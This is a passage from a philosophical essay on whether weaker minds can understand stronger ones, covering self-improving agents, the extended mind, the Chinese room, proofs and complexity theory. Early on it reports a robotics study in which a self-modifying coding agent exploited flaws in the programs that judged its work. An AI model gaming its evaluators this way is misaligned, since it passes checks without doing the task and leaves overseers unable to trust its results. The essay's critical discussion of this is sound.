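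When the agents went on rewriting everything for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference small enough to be chance. Experience had given the first group a large head start, but there is little sign that it raised their final score. *Hyperagents* doesn't claim to show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a reason to expect a limit. If each round raises a score that can't go above 1, the total gain can't exceed the gap between the starting score and 1, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. A language model that never changes therefore has some ceiling, however cleverly the code around it develops. The agent can still gain abilities before then. It might write a script for testing programs in isolation, which would let it check repairs that it couldn't check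 before. But the theorem doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, and any score with a maximum levels off for strong agents as well as weak ones. The result would count against parity only if the weaker model's ceiling were lower than the stronger one's.

A bigger difficulty for all these systems is that somebody has to supply the tests. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) followed a coding agent through 123 rounds of developing skills for a simulated robot. The agent discovered some real abilities, but it also exploited mistakes in the programs that judged its work, and only people could correct those programs. This was a single run with three tasks in one simulated kitchen, so other agents might do better. Still, it shows how a self-modifying agent can get better at passing its tests instead of at the task, without noticing.

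There are two good replies to the objection that a weaker mind couldn't recognise an improvement to itself. The first is that experiments can test some of the results. An altered mind's successful predictions would count in its favour even if the original mind couldn't follow its reasoning, as with a stronger mind's theory of consciousness. The second is that a more capable mind could design the improvement, as people would for Vinge's dog. Catching up would then depend on getting that help and trusting whoever gave it. Neither reply works well for subjects such as philosophy, where experiments can't check the answers and a persuasive mistake might look like an insight.

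### When a notebook becomes part of a mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can already be part of a mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. We would say that Inga knew where the museum was even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also knew where it was before he looked it up, since his notebook does for him what her memory does for her. It matters that Otto nearly always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, so a library book he consulted once wouldn't count.

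If Clark and Chalmers are right, the line between a bare mind and a mind with tools is less sharp than it looks, and Egan can say that his notebook changes the thinker. But Otto's notebook replaces the kind of memory that stores addresses. Otto still has to read an entry before he can use it, and he can't keep any more entries in mind at once than he could before. Clark and Chalmers therefore don't answer Striepe, because a notebook can be part of someone's mind without enlarging their working memory.

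Another of their examples gives Egan more support. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players often use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. For this task, the screen is faster than working memory. How fast a mind can get at information and change it seems to matter more than whether the information is inside the head. A notebook that responded that quickly to every thought might serve as a larger working memory. Paper can't respond that quickly, which is why people have looked to implants.

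### What brain implants have done

Vinge expected the connection between brain and computer to be the hard part. He thought even 100 bits a second would be very useful to people who could no longer communicate after a stroke. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but only with an enormous number of electrodes in exactly the right places. Adding a fast new channel to the brain would be harder still, and he doubted that an adult brain could use one. He suggested putting the connections into animal embryos, so that each brain would grow around them.

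Implants have since allowed people with paralysis to move a cursor and to produce words on a screen by trying to speak. These devices pick up signals from the parts of the brain that control movement and speech, so they help people express their thoughts but don't increase their capacity to think.

Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to improving memory itself in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). Their patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. The researchers recorded its activity while the patients remembered pictures, and worked out which patterns occurred when they remembered correctly. They then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns while the patients looked at new pictures. The patients became about a third better at picking out the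 right picture after a delay.

Hampson's experiment is evidence that a device can improve a person's memory. It helped patients store a picture more reliably, but it didn't test whether they could hold more ideas in mind at once and combine them. Giving a healthy person a larger working memory would be a different achievement, which neither this experiment nor the paralysis trials attempted. Even then, she might not be able to use the extra capacity straight away. If learning to use it took years, the change would be more like growing up than like installing a part.

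### Whether it would still be the same mind

A mind might change so much that the mind that ends up understanding is a different one. If a surgeon rewired a dog's entire brain to match a physicist's, the result might understand quantum theory, but it would be odd to say that the dog understood it.

Vinge raises this worry about people who live for a very long time. He thinks that a mind whose capacity stays the same can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would seem more like a repeating tape than a person. A machine with ten on-off switches, for example, has only 1,024 possible arrangements. If nothing from outside affects it and each arrangement determines the next, it must return to an earlier one within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same loop forever. A brain has vastly more arrangements and the world keeps affecting it, so Vinge's few thousand years is only a guess.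 But to use unlimited time, a mind has to grow or keep adding to a notebook. If the mind grows enough and then looks back, Vinge asks, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

A forty-year-old physicist remembers almost nothing of being four, and her brain has changed enormously, yet nobody thinks a different person learned the physics. She changed gradually, each stage growing out of the one before. Vinge himself says the later mind would be everything the original was, and much more. If an altered mind kept its memories and could explain how it reached its new ideas, it would be natural to say that the original had learned them. The dog doesn't meet these conditions because nothing of its own way of thinking survives.

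Many cases would fall between the physicist and the dog, and there may not always be a fact about which side of the line they are on. The answer may depend on why someone is asking. If I want to know whether I could come to understand what a far more capable mind does, gradual growth should count. But if I have to decide tomorrow whether to trust that mind's advice, it doesn't help me that some distant successor of mine could follow the reasoning.

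### If the stronger mind improves too

Even if a weaker mind can keep improving and remain itself, a stronger one may improve at the same time. The code that let Qwen outperform GPT-5 also worked well for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and stronger minds can probably benefit from better tools too.

Whether this prevents parity depends on how far understanding can improve. If Aaronson is right that there is a highest kind of computing machine, and understanding has a ceiling too, the weaker mind can still reach that ceiling, but later than the stronger one. The stronger mind may still know much more and think faster.

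Suppose instead that Yudkowsky is right and the ladder has no top. Let the weaker mind start at rung 0 and climb one rung a year, while the stronger starts at rung 10 and climbs two. After fifty years the weaker mind is at rung 50 and the stronger is at rung 110, which the weaker one will reach in year 110. The weaker mind will eventually understand whatever the stronger one understands on any given day, but it will never draw level, and over those fifty years the gap grows from 10 rungs to 60.

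In this example, the weaker mind can eventually understand any particular truth, so a defender of universality might be satisfied. But there is never a time when it understands everything the stronger mind does. The example also assumes that the weaker mind can always find the next rung and that nothing stops it from climbing. A weaker mind that got stuck at rung 30 would fall behind for good, and a stronger mind that wanted to stay ahead might stop it from climbing further.

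## Is carrying out the steps the same as understanding?

A weaker mind that can't change itself might still try to follow a stronger mind's thinking one step at a time. If the stronger mind is a computer program, a person with enough paper could run it by hand. Aaronson's idea of replaying a faster thinker in slow motion relies on something like this. The work would take an extremely long time, and the person might finish it without understanding anything new.

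### Twenty poodles

In a post to an online mailing list, Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked whether a human brain would be a superintelligence if someone simply sped it up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. He thought that the human brain could be, because he assumed that a Turing machine can compute whatever a finite superintelligence does, and a person with enough scrap paper, time and patience could run the same program. He then argued, partly for fun, that even dogs could perform like geniuses. His recipe goes roughly like this:

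1. Train twenty poodles for a few months in the basic operations of a Turing machine. Each dog sees coloured lights as its input and responds by pushing with a paw.
2. Copy the dogs' brains into a simulation on an enormous computer.
3. Show the simulated dogs a tape by stimulating their optic nerves, and read their responses from their motor nerves. Write the instructions on one side of the tape, so that the dogs don't have to remember them.
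4. Take a majority vote at every step, because bored dogs make mistakes but don't all get bored at the same moment. Give any dog that disagrees with the majority a simulated electric shock.
5. Put a program on the tape. It could be a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

The vote would work well. If each dog made a mistake once in twenty steps, and the mistakes were independent, most of the dogs would be wrong on the same step less than once in a billion steps. Simulating a brain would take far more than a billion steps, but Bostrom could make such errors much rarer by adding more dogs.

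Yudkowsky (1997) replied in *Re: Genius dogs* that the program would be intelligent and the dogs would not, and that it makes no difference whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer carries out the operations. This seems right. If someone replaced the genius's program with one that simulated a very dull person, the dogs would need no new training, but the answers would get much worse. Well-trained pigeons running the genius's program would give the same answers as the poodles.

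Bostrom may have agreed about the dogs, since he credited the "dog house" as a whole with the feats of genius. But he also wrote that a sped-up person "could be a superintelligence" if she ran the right program, which gives the person credit for what the program does.

### The man in the Chinese room

Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he was making much the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. A man who speaks English but no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the instructions and sends back answers so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker is in the room, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that no computer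 could understand Chinese just by running a program, because the computer has nothing that the man lacks.

Bostrom and Searle both tied the intelligence of the whole arrangement to the person carrying out the steps. Bostrom reasoned that the person could be a superintelligence because the arrangement would perform like one, while Searle reasoned that nothing in the room understands Chinese because the man doesn't.

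Many philosophers answer Searle with what he called the systems reply. They say that the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. A story that Anatoly Dneprov published in 1961 makes this easier to imagine. For four hours, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium do small calculations on binary numbers and pass on the results. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. If anything in the stadium understood Portuguese, it wasn't any one student. (Dneprov's hero thinks that nothing did.)

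Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. David Cole and Ned Block argue that this would put two minds in one head. If someone asked the man in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer wouldn't describe his breakfast, because his memories play no part in producing it. Jack Copeland points out that when we catch a cricket ball, our brains solve equations that we may not be able to solve ourselves. By contrast, the physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that people could produce an understanding by their own work without it affecting their awareness at all.

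Philosophers still disagree about whether anything in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. But Searle and the defenders of the systems reply agree that the man in the room doesn't, and this matters more for comparing weaker and stronger minds. A few critics think even the man might understand Chinese, despite saying he doesn't.

### What the person with the notebook gains

Suppose a person uses Egan's very large notebook to run the program of an alien physicist. If Searle is right, running it produces no understanding of the alien's physics. If the systems reply is right, the person and the notebook together understand it. Either way, it doesn't follow that the person alone understands it.

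Turing wrote a chess program in 1948 for a person to carry out on paper. The operator doesn't need to know the rules of chess, or even that "N–QB7" is a move. If someone asks her why the knight moved, she can only point to an instruction. If a misprint makes the program give away its queen, she will write down the move without objecting. She therefore doesn't understand the moves in this report's sense, although the program may play a decent game.

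If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, as Clark and Chalmers argued, perhaps the notebook containing the chess program is part of the operator's mind. But Otto knows what "53rd Street" means and can combine it with other things he knows, such as how to get there. The operator can't connect the program's symbols with anything else she knows.

If she ran the chess program for years, she might notice patterns and work out some of the rules. She would learn them by studying the program, which she doesn't have to do to run it. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain would be much harder to learn from, because each step would show only what one neuron did, not what the brain was thinking about.

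### Explanation instead of simulation

A commenter in *greg egan and the incomprehensible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine but can't be taught linear algebra, so there are problems they can't even represent. The commenter expects that there are likewise many ideas that no human brain could grasp, even though a human could run a program that did grasp them.

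In linear algebra, grids of numbers called matrices can represent movements. The matrix with 0 and −1 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row represents a quarter turn. Someone who knows only the rule for multiplying matrices can multiply this one by itself and get a matrix with −1 and 0 in its top row and 0 and −1 in its bottom row. A person who understands the subject also sees that the result is a half turn, because it combines two quarter turns, and knows without calculating that four quarter turns bring everything back to where it started.

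The commenter offers no evidence that the people in the example couldn't learn this with better teaching and more years. Deutsch would presumably say about them what he said about Brett Hall and Mandarin. The poodle example avoids this weakness, because nobody expects that poodles could learn linear algebra, even though after their training they could help to run any program. So being able to carry out every program doesn't guarantee being able to learn every subject.

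A defender of universality can answer that a learner needs only a good explanation from the stronger mind and doesn't have to simulate it. Egan's billion-year-old aliens would tell us what they know rather than give us their program to run. Students learn calculus without reproducing all of Isaac Newton's thoughts.

This is a good answer, and the way mathematicians learn from one another supports it. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that one specialist can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in a few minutes. The same proof takes an hour to explain in a talk to specialists, and they need hours or days to read it as a paper. Talking in person is quicker because people can draw pictures, gesture and ask about the part they don't follow.

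Thurston also calls the transfer of understanding "hard and tricky". He says most of the audience gets little from an average talk for mathematicians from different fields, and some may be lost within five minutes. He puts much of this down to each field having its own language and culture. That favours the universalist, since people can learn a language and a culture. But in all his examples, humans explain things that a human had already understood. They don't show that a stronger mind could find a way to explain everything it knew to a weaker one.

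Anyone who can reliably get from one equation to the next can in principle follow a proof of any length, even if she can keep only a few equations in mind at once. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests that a proof would therefore always be enough, but she may follow it without understanding why the result holds.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. (Countries that meet only at a point may match, and each country has to be in one piece.) Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852.

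Part of the proof is easy to understand. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Leave one country blank. The rest form a smaller map, so four colours must be enough for them. If the blank country has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is left over for it.

Now suppose the blank country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Start at the red neighbour and mark every country you can reach by passing only through red and green countries. If you don't reach the green neighbour, swap red and green throughout the marked area. The red neighbour turns green, and you can colour the blank country red. If you do reach the green neighbour, the marked countries and the blank one contain a ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow on the other. No chain of blue and yellow countries can cross that ring, so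 you can start at the blue neighbour and swap blue and yellow instead. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain a country with four neighbours or fewer.

A reader who understands this can explain it to someone else and will object if anyone tries to swap the colours in only half of the marked area.

In any such map the average number of neighbours is below six, so some country has at most five. That leaves only the case of five neighbours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that seemed to deal with it, but Percy Heawood found the mistake in the proof eleven years later.

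Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by considering larger clusters of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one cluster from a long list, but also that it couldn't contain any of them, so no such map exists. The list had 1,482 clusters according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) gives the number as 1,834 and says a computer ran for over a month to check them.

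Every correct proof since then has also needed a computer. A proof from 1997 uses 633 clusters. Inoue and colleagues use more than 8,200 because they prove the stronger result that every large map contains many of these clusters, or of certain short rings of countries that are just as useful. Their programs handle more than 2 to the power of 100 possible arrangements of neighbouring countries by sorting them into groups. They write that "no human needs to look at" the list of clusters.

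Suppose a patient person checked all 1,482 clusters by hand and found that each one passed. She would have followed every step and would know that the theorem is true. If someone asked her why no map needs five colours, she could describe the general plan, but beyond that she could only say that all 1,482 cases had worked out.

Appel and Haken's proof was controversial. Thurston thought this was because people still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He compared these people to beginners who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then find that the list isn't what they wanted. The mathematician Efim Zelmanov writes in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) that if a computer approved a proof but he couldn't see its big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem. NPR's *AI solved one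 of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians have made a similar complaint about a 166-page proof written by an AI.

The theorem shows that a person can check a result without grasping why it holds, but it's a poor example of a truth that people can't understand. There may be no deeper reason why it holds. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes Ian Stewart's warning that it is probably naive to expect every provable theorem to have an "intellectually satisfying proof". If this one has none, a stronger mind would only get through the cases faster. Some experts suggest in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) that there may instead be a short proof that nobody has found yet. People might understand that proof easily. Or a mind with a much larger working memory might see a pattern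 in the clusters that nobody can see by looking at them one at a time. That would support Striepe, but nobody knows whether there is such a pattern.

People can also understand a proof without carrying out all its steps. Inoue and colleagues use a computer for cases where the code is easier to understand than working through them by hand, and they intend people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs. One of them, Carsten Thomassen, compares the clusters to handles for grasping a map, and says in Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem* that nobody had known there were so many. A reader who knows what the programs check, and why that is enough, understands more of the proof than someone who carries out the programs' steps by hand without knowing their purpose.

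### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding helps explain what the patient checker lacks. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), he argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He calls the description she keeps in mind a "kernel". To remember a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, for example, you need only the rule and the first digit.

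Wilkenfeld knew a student who memorised a long proof in logic word for word so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one line, he would not have known how to continue. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system and can work out the rest. Wilkenfeld compares the student to a logician in Searle's Chinese room.

The argument about four neighbours compresses well. Someone who forgets the details can rebuild them from the idea that a ring separates what is inside it from what is outside. The list of clusters doesn't compress like this, at least for people. If the patient checker lost a page of her notes, she would have to do a new search to find out which clusters had been on it, because she couldn't work them out from the other pages.

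One could object that a computer can compress a file without understanding what is in it. Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about people, and that the kinds of compression people can use generally improve their understanding.

A harder case comes from the guess in Bostrom's post that a general algorithm for intelligence might be simple enough for a person to memorise. Someone who memorised it could produce a genius's answers from a very short description, so on Wilkenfeld's definition she might seem to understand whatever the genius understands. Wilkenfeld could reply that the answers have to be useful to her, which would rule out answers in a language she can't read. But if the program writes in English, she could answer a physics question correctly after an enormous amount of working by hand, and the answer would be as new to her as if a physicist had sent it in a letter. Understanding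 therefore requires her to see how the answers follow from the short description, as well as being able to produce them from it.

If the letter explained the physics well, she might come to understand the physics by reading it. Running the program would have given her the explanation, but she would still have to learn from it in the ordinary way.

Whether such a teacher could always succeed depends partly on what counts as a short explanation. Thurston lists several ways to think about the derivative, which measures how fast one quantity changes as another does. One is the slope of a curve. Another, which he numbers 37, is a single sentence containing the phrase "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle". It is short only for someone who already knows the terms. A beginner would have to learn each one from simpler terms. According to the universality thesis, a person could learn any idea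 this way if another mind can explain it. If Striepe is right, some ideas might have too many parts for a learner to hold in mind together, even if she knew each part well, leaving her with something close to psychological closure.

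## What computation theory says about exchanging time and memory

Striepe doubts that patience can make up for a small working memory. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about the similar question of when a machine can manage with less memory by working longer.

### A machine with four bits

Suppose a machine has four on-off switches (four bits of memory), and nothing else in it changes. The switches can represent the numbers 0 to 15, so the machine has 16 possible configurations. It searches for the smallest positive number divisible by 2, 3 and 5 by testing 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping if a number passes. The answer is 30, but after testing 15 the machine can't store 16. Its switches go back to 0 and it tests the same numbers again, forever. With a fifth switch it could count to 31, and it would find the answer on the thirtieth test.

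This is the kind of loop Vinge expected of a mind that never grows. In general, a machine with S bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, has 2^S configurations, so within 2^S steps it either stops or starts to repeat itself.

A better program could do this job with four switches by testing only even numbers and storing half of each, since half of 30 is 15, the largest number four switches can store. Choosing carefully what to store makes a small memory more useful, but no program can take a four-bit machine through more than 16 configurations. Information from outside doesn't remove this limit. If the machine counts people entering a hall, it will be in the same configuration after 16 people as after none, and extra time won't help it distinguish the two cases.

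A machine with more memory can run longer before it has to repeat a configuration. With only 100 bits, at a billion steps a second, it could run for 40 trillion years. A brain stores far more than that, so nobody will live long enough to run out of configurations. This limit matters only if time is unlimited, and Egan's notebook avoids it because the notebook can grow.

### Problems that need more memory or more time

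Real notebooks and lifetimes have limits, and theorists have proved that raising limits on memory or time makes more problems solvable. In these proofs, the limit depends on the length of the problem, so one group of programs might use n bits of memory on a problem n symbols long, and another group n². According to the space hierarchy theorem of 1965, if one memory limit grows faster than another, programs can solve some problems within the larger limit that no program can solve within the smaller one, however long it runs. (The theorem assumes that the limits are reasonably easy to compute.) Similarly, according to the time hierarchy theorem, programs given enough extra steps can solve problems that no program could solve in the original number of steps, whatever its memory.

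Both proofs use a program, here called Contrary, whose input is the text of another program that answers yes or no. Contrary runs that program on that program's own text, within the smaller limit, and gives the opposite answer. Contrary can detect when the other program is stuck in a loop by counting steps, because a program with S bits of memory must repeat itself within 2 to the power of S steps. No program within the smaller limit can always agree with Contrary, because when given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. Contrary itself needs a higher limit because it has to run the other program and keep track of it.

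These theorems apply to any two minds that have to finish within some limit, and they show that a mind with a smaller memory can never do some of what a larger memory makes possible. They don't distinguish between two minds that both have unlimited time and paper, since neither has a limit to raise.

The theorems prove that hard problems exist, but they rarely show how hard a familiar problem is, and computer scientists often have only conjectures about that. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, concerns the search for a way to assign true or false to the components of a compound statement so that the whole statement is true. It holds that for statements of a certain simple form, the search time must grow exponentially with the number of components, as it does with a truth table. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a faster method. *ETH is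 Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as refuted, although The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that the people who first proposed it were still helping to organise an independent review. The improvement is slight and doesn't refute an older, weaker conjecture. But anyone who used the hypothesis to say what no mind could do was relying on an unproved claim. The hierarchy theorems are proved, so a discovery of this kind can't overturn them.

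### Saving memory by doing the work again

A Turing machine reaches at most one new square of each tape per step, so a run of t steps can't use more than about t squares. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that another machine could get the same result with roughly t divided by log t squares, where log t is the number of times you have to halve t to get down to 1. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced this to roughly the square root of the product of t and log t. For a run of a trillion steps, log t is about 40. If we ignore constant factors, the memory needed falls from a trillion squares to 25 billion with the 1975 method, and to about 6 million with Williams's.

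Williams saves memory by recomputing results instead of storing them. He divides the run into blocks of steps. To simulate the last block, a machine needs only what a few earlier blocks left on the parts of the tape that the last block uses. Each of those blocks depends in turn on a few blocks before it, and so on back to the start. Williams uses a method James Cook and Ian Mertz found in 2024 to reuse the same memory at every stage. Without it, the machine would have to keep unfinished results at every stage, and the recomputing would save no memory. Longer blocks take more memory to simulate, but shorter blocks take more memory to keep track of the machine's place in the run, so Williams chose the length that balances the two.

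Saving memory this way takes an enormous amount of time. The time for each calculation grows exponentially with b, the number of steps in a block. In the trillion-step example, b is about 6 million, so one calculation could take something like 2 to the power of 6 million steps, a number almost two million digits long. Williams asks whether memory can be saved with a smaller increase in time, and expects such a method to be difficult to find.

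His theorem is for Turing machines with several tapes. He doesn't know how to extend it to machines that can jump straight to any item in memory, as ordinary computers do, unless it is easy to work out in advance which item they will need at each step. His method also fails for machines that use chance, because a machine that recomputes a step has to get the same coin toss as before. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) offers a method for those machines, but it would reduce the memory needed for a trillion steps by a factor of only about six, and it relies on an Anthropic preprint that no referee has checked. Brains are noisy, so the difficulty with chance could matter to someone who wanted to replay one particular train of thought.

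Williams also used his theorem to show that some problems solvable with s bits of memory need nearly s² steps. Suppose every problem solvable with s bits could be solved in about s to the power of 1.8 steps. His simulation would then solve them all with only about s to the power of 0.9 bits, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem. The same argument works for any power below 2. Theorists widely believe that some of these problems need vastly more steps, but as of 2025 nobody had proved it.

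### What it would cost to run a brain by hand

A person with plenty of paper wouldn't need Williams's method, and could simulate another mind much more directly. The amount of work this takes depends on how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it. He measured computing in floating-point operations, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He gave less than a one in ten chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

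A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need this long for each second of the simulated brain's thinking:

| Operations the brain is assumed to need per second | Time by hand for one simulated second |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 320,000 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million years |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.2 billion years |
| 10²¹ | 32 trillion years |

At the middle figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person doing one operation per second would need 1.9 billion years to work through one minute of thought. The real time would be longer, since few people can multiply two long numbers in a second. Carlsmith warns that his estimates are rough. He also assumes that somebody already has the right program, which may be very hard to write.

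The notebook would have to be very large. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the connections between its neurons. On ordinary paper, with 2,000 characters on each side of a sheet, that would make a pile about 250,000 kilometres high, roughly two-thirds of the way to the moon. Izhikevich didn't have that much computer memory, so he used the same approach as Williams and had his program work out the brain's wiring again at every step instead of storing it.

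Aaronson's slow motion would take far less time than this, because we would follow the faster person's thoughts by thinking them ourselves. We would be ten thousand times slower, rather than 10¹⁵ times. But this works only if our brains can already have those thoughts. If they can't, we would again need pencil and paper.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether complexity theory limits what machines can achieve, tests the argument from universal computers by imagining an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant, and somebody would first have to set the ant up to use them. The last point is the most troublesome for Egan, because an unlimited notebook doesn't help a mind that doesn't know what to write in it.

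### Searching through every program

Leonid Levin found a method that needs very little knowledge to start with and works for problems whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. One example is splitting a large number into its prime factors, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes how Levin's search runs every possible program in parallel and checks whatever each one produces. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time.

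Suppose the best program for some problem is 3 bits long and takes 40 steps. The search spends one-eighth of its time on that program, because 2 × 2 × 2 is 8, so it finds the answer after about 320 steps. If the best program is 10 bits long, the search takes about 1,024 times as long as that program would by itself. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the factor as 2 to the power of the length of the fastest solver. The factor doubles with each added bit because there are twice as many programs to try, and the search has no way to identify the right one in advance.

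The search program is short and simple, yet on problems of this kind it matches the best possible solver up to a constant factor. Theorists can call the method optimal because that factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem. In one respect this is strong support for universality, since a stupid searcher and a brilliant solver would differ only in speed.

But if the best solver is 100 bits long, about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, the factor is about 10³⁰. If that solver needs one second, the search needs around 40 thousand billion billion years. *The New AI*, Schmidhuber's survey of such methods, says the factor "may be huge". It also describes a method by Marcus Hutter that covers problems whose answers are harder to check. Hutter's method has a much smaller factor, but it first has to search through possible proofs, which may also add a huge delay.

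Levin's search also shows that learning an idea from someone who has it can take far less time than discovering it alone. If a teacher supplied the 100-bit solver, the learner could copy it down in a couple of minutes and avoid the whole factor of 10³⁰. If the teacher supplied only the first 90 bits, the learner would have to search for just the last 10, and the factor would fall to about 1,000.

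### Why good predictors must be complex

Slow search addresses only a weaker mind's shortage of time. Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that some programs can never learn what others can, even with unlimited time, storage and data.

Legg's predictors are programs that read the digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s so far and guess the next one. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that generates it. He proves that any predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be at least about that complex itself.

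The proof uses the same trick as Contrary. Suppose a predictor always guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. We can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its guess. At the start there is a tie, so it guesses 0 and the first digit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and the next digit is 0. That makes another tie, so the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but this predictor will be wrong every time, however many digits it has seen.

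The same construction defeats any predictor. The program that generates the sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must be complex. Legg points out that guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem. Complexity alone isn't enough, since filling a predictor with useless digits would make it complex without making it any better.

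Legg also showed that a predictor doesn't have to be much more complex than this minimum. A short search program and a single number are enough to learn every sequence up to complexity n. The search program runs all programs up to length n and follows one whose output matches the digits so far. Some programs produce a few digits and then get stuck, and the search alone can't determine whether to keep waiting for them. The number is the count of programs that will go on producing digits forever. Once that many have produced enough digits, the search can stop waiting for the rest. For n of 1,000, the number has about 300 decimal digits.

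In a sense, a teacher could get a weaker predictor past the limit by giving it the postcard, because it could then learn sequences that it couldn't learn before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts the postcard as part of the predictor and so treats a predictor with the postcard as more complex than one without it. A simple predictor can't work out the number on the postcard alone, because it could then learn those sequences without help, which Legg has shown is impossible. Watching the sequence for longer won't supply the number either. The predictor's own notes therefore don't help here, but notes from a better-informed mind might, although that mind would have the same difficulty getting the number.

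Legg showed that for any level of complexity, there are sequences that only predictors of about that complexity or more can learn. This looks like a proof of Yudkowsky's ladder for prediction, but these sequences are practically impossible to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n digits, it runs all programs up to length n for a fixed number of steps and uses the first one whose output matches those digits to predict the next. It might need about 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next digit after the first 100, but it would eventually stop making mistakes. Limiting the memory of the machines that generate the sequences also makes all the sequences learnable, because a machine with a fixed memory soon has to repeat itself.

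So a version of the universality thesis is true for every sequence that anyone could actually compute, provided the learner has the right program. The predictor that guesses the more common digit has the wrong program, and it will never learn 1, 0, 1, 0, however much time it has. Deutsch and Egan think that human minds are like the short universal predictor. McGinn thinks that in at least one subject we are like the predictor that guesses the more common digit. Legg's theorem is consistent with both views, and nobody knows the human program well enough to say which is right.

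If a better program did exist, proving that it was better might be hard. Legg showed that above a certain level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, a consistent system of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor can learn everything up to that level. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could therefore never adopt one of these predictors on the basis of such a proof, though a mind that learned by experiment might adopt one.

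### Prediction without understanding

These theorems are about which answers a machine can produce, and how many steps and how much memory it needs. None of them defines understanding. A predictor might continue the energies of the electron in the box from 1, 4, 9 and 16 to 25, and never make a mistake, without containing anything about waves. Legg's short universal predictor would do it by trying programs until one fitted. Wilkenfeld might say that a very short program for the energies is a good start, since he thinks understanding involves compression. But the shortest program for a sequence could be too tangled for anyone to understand, and a person who copied it out would understand no more than Bostrom's poodles.

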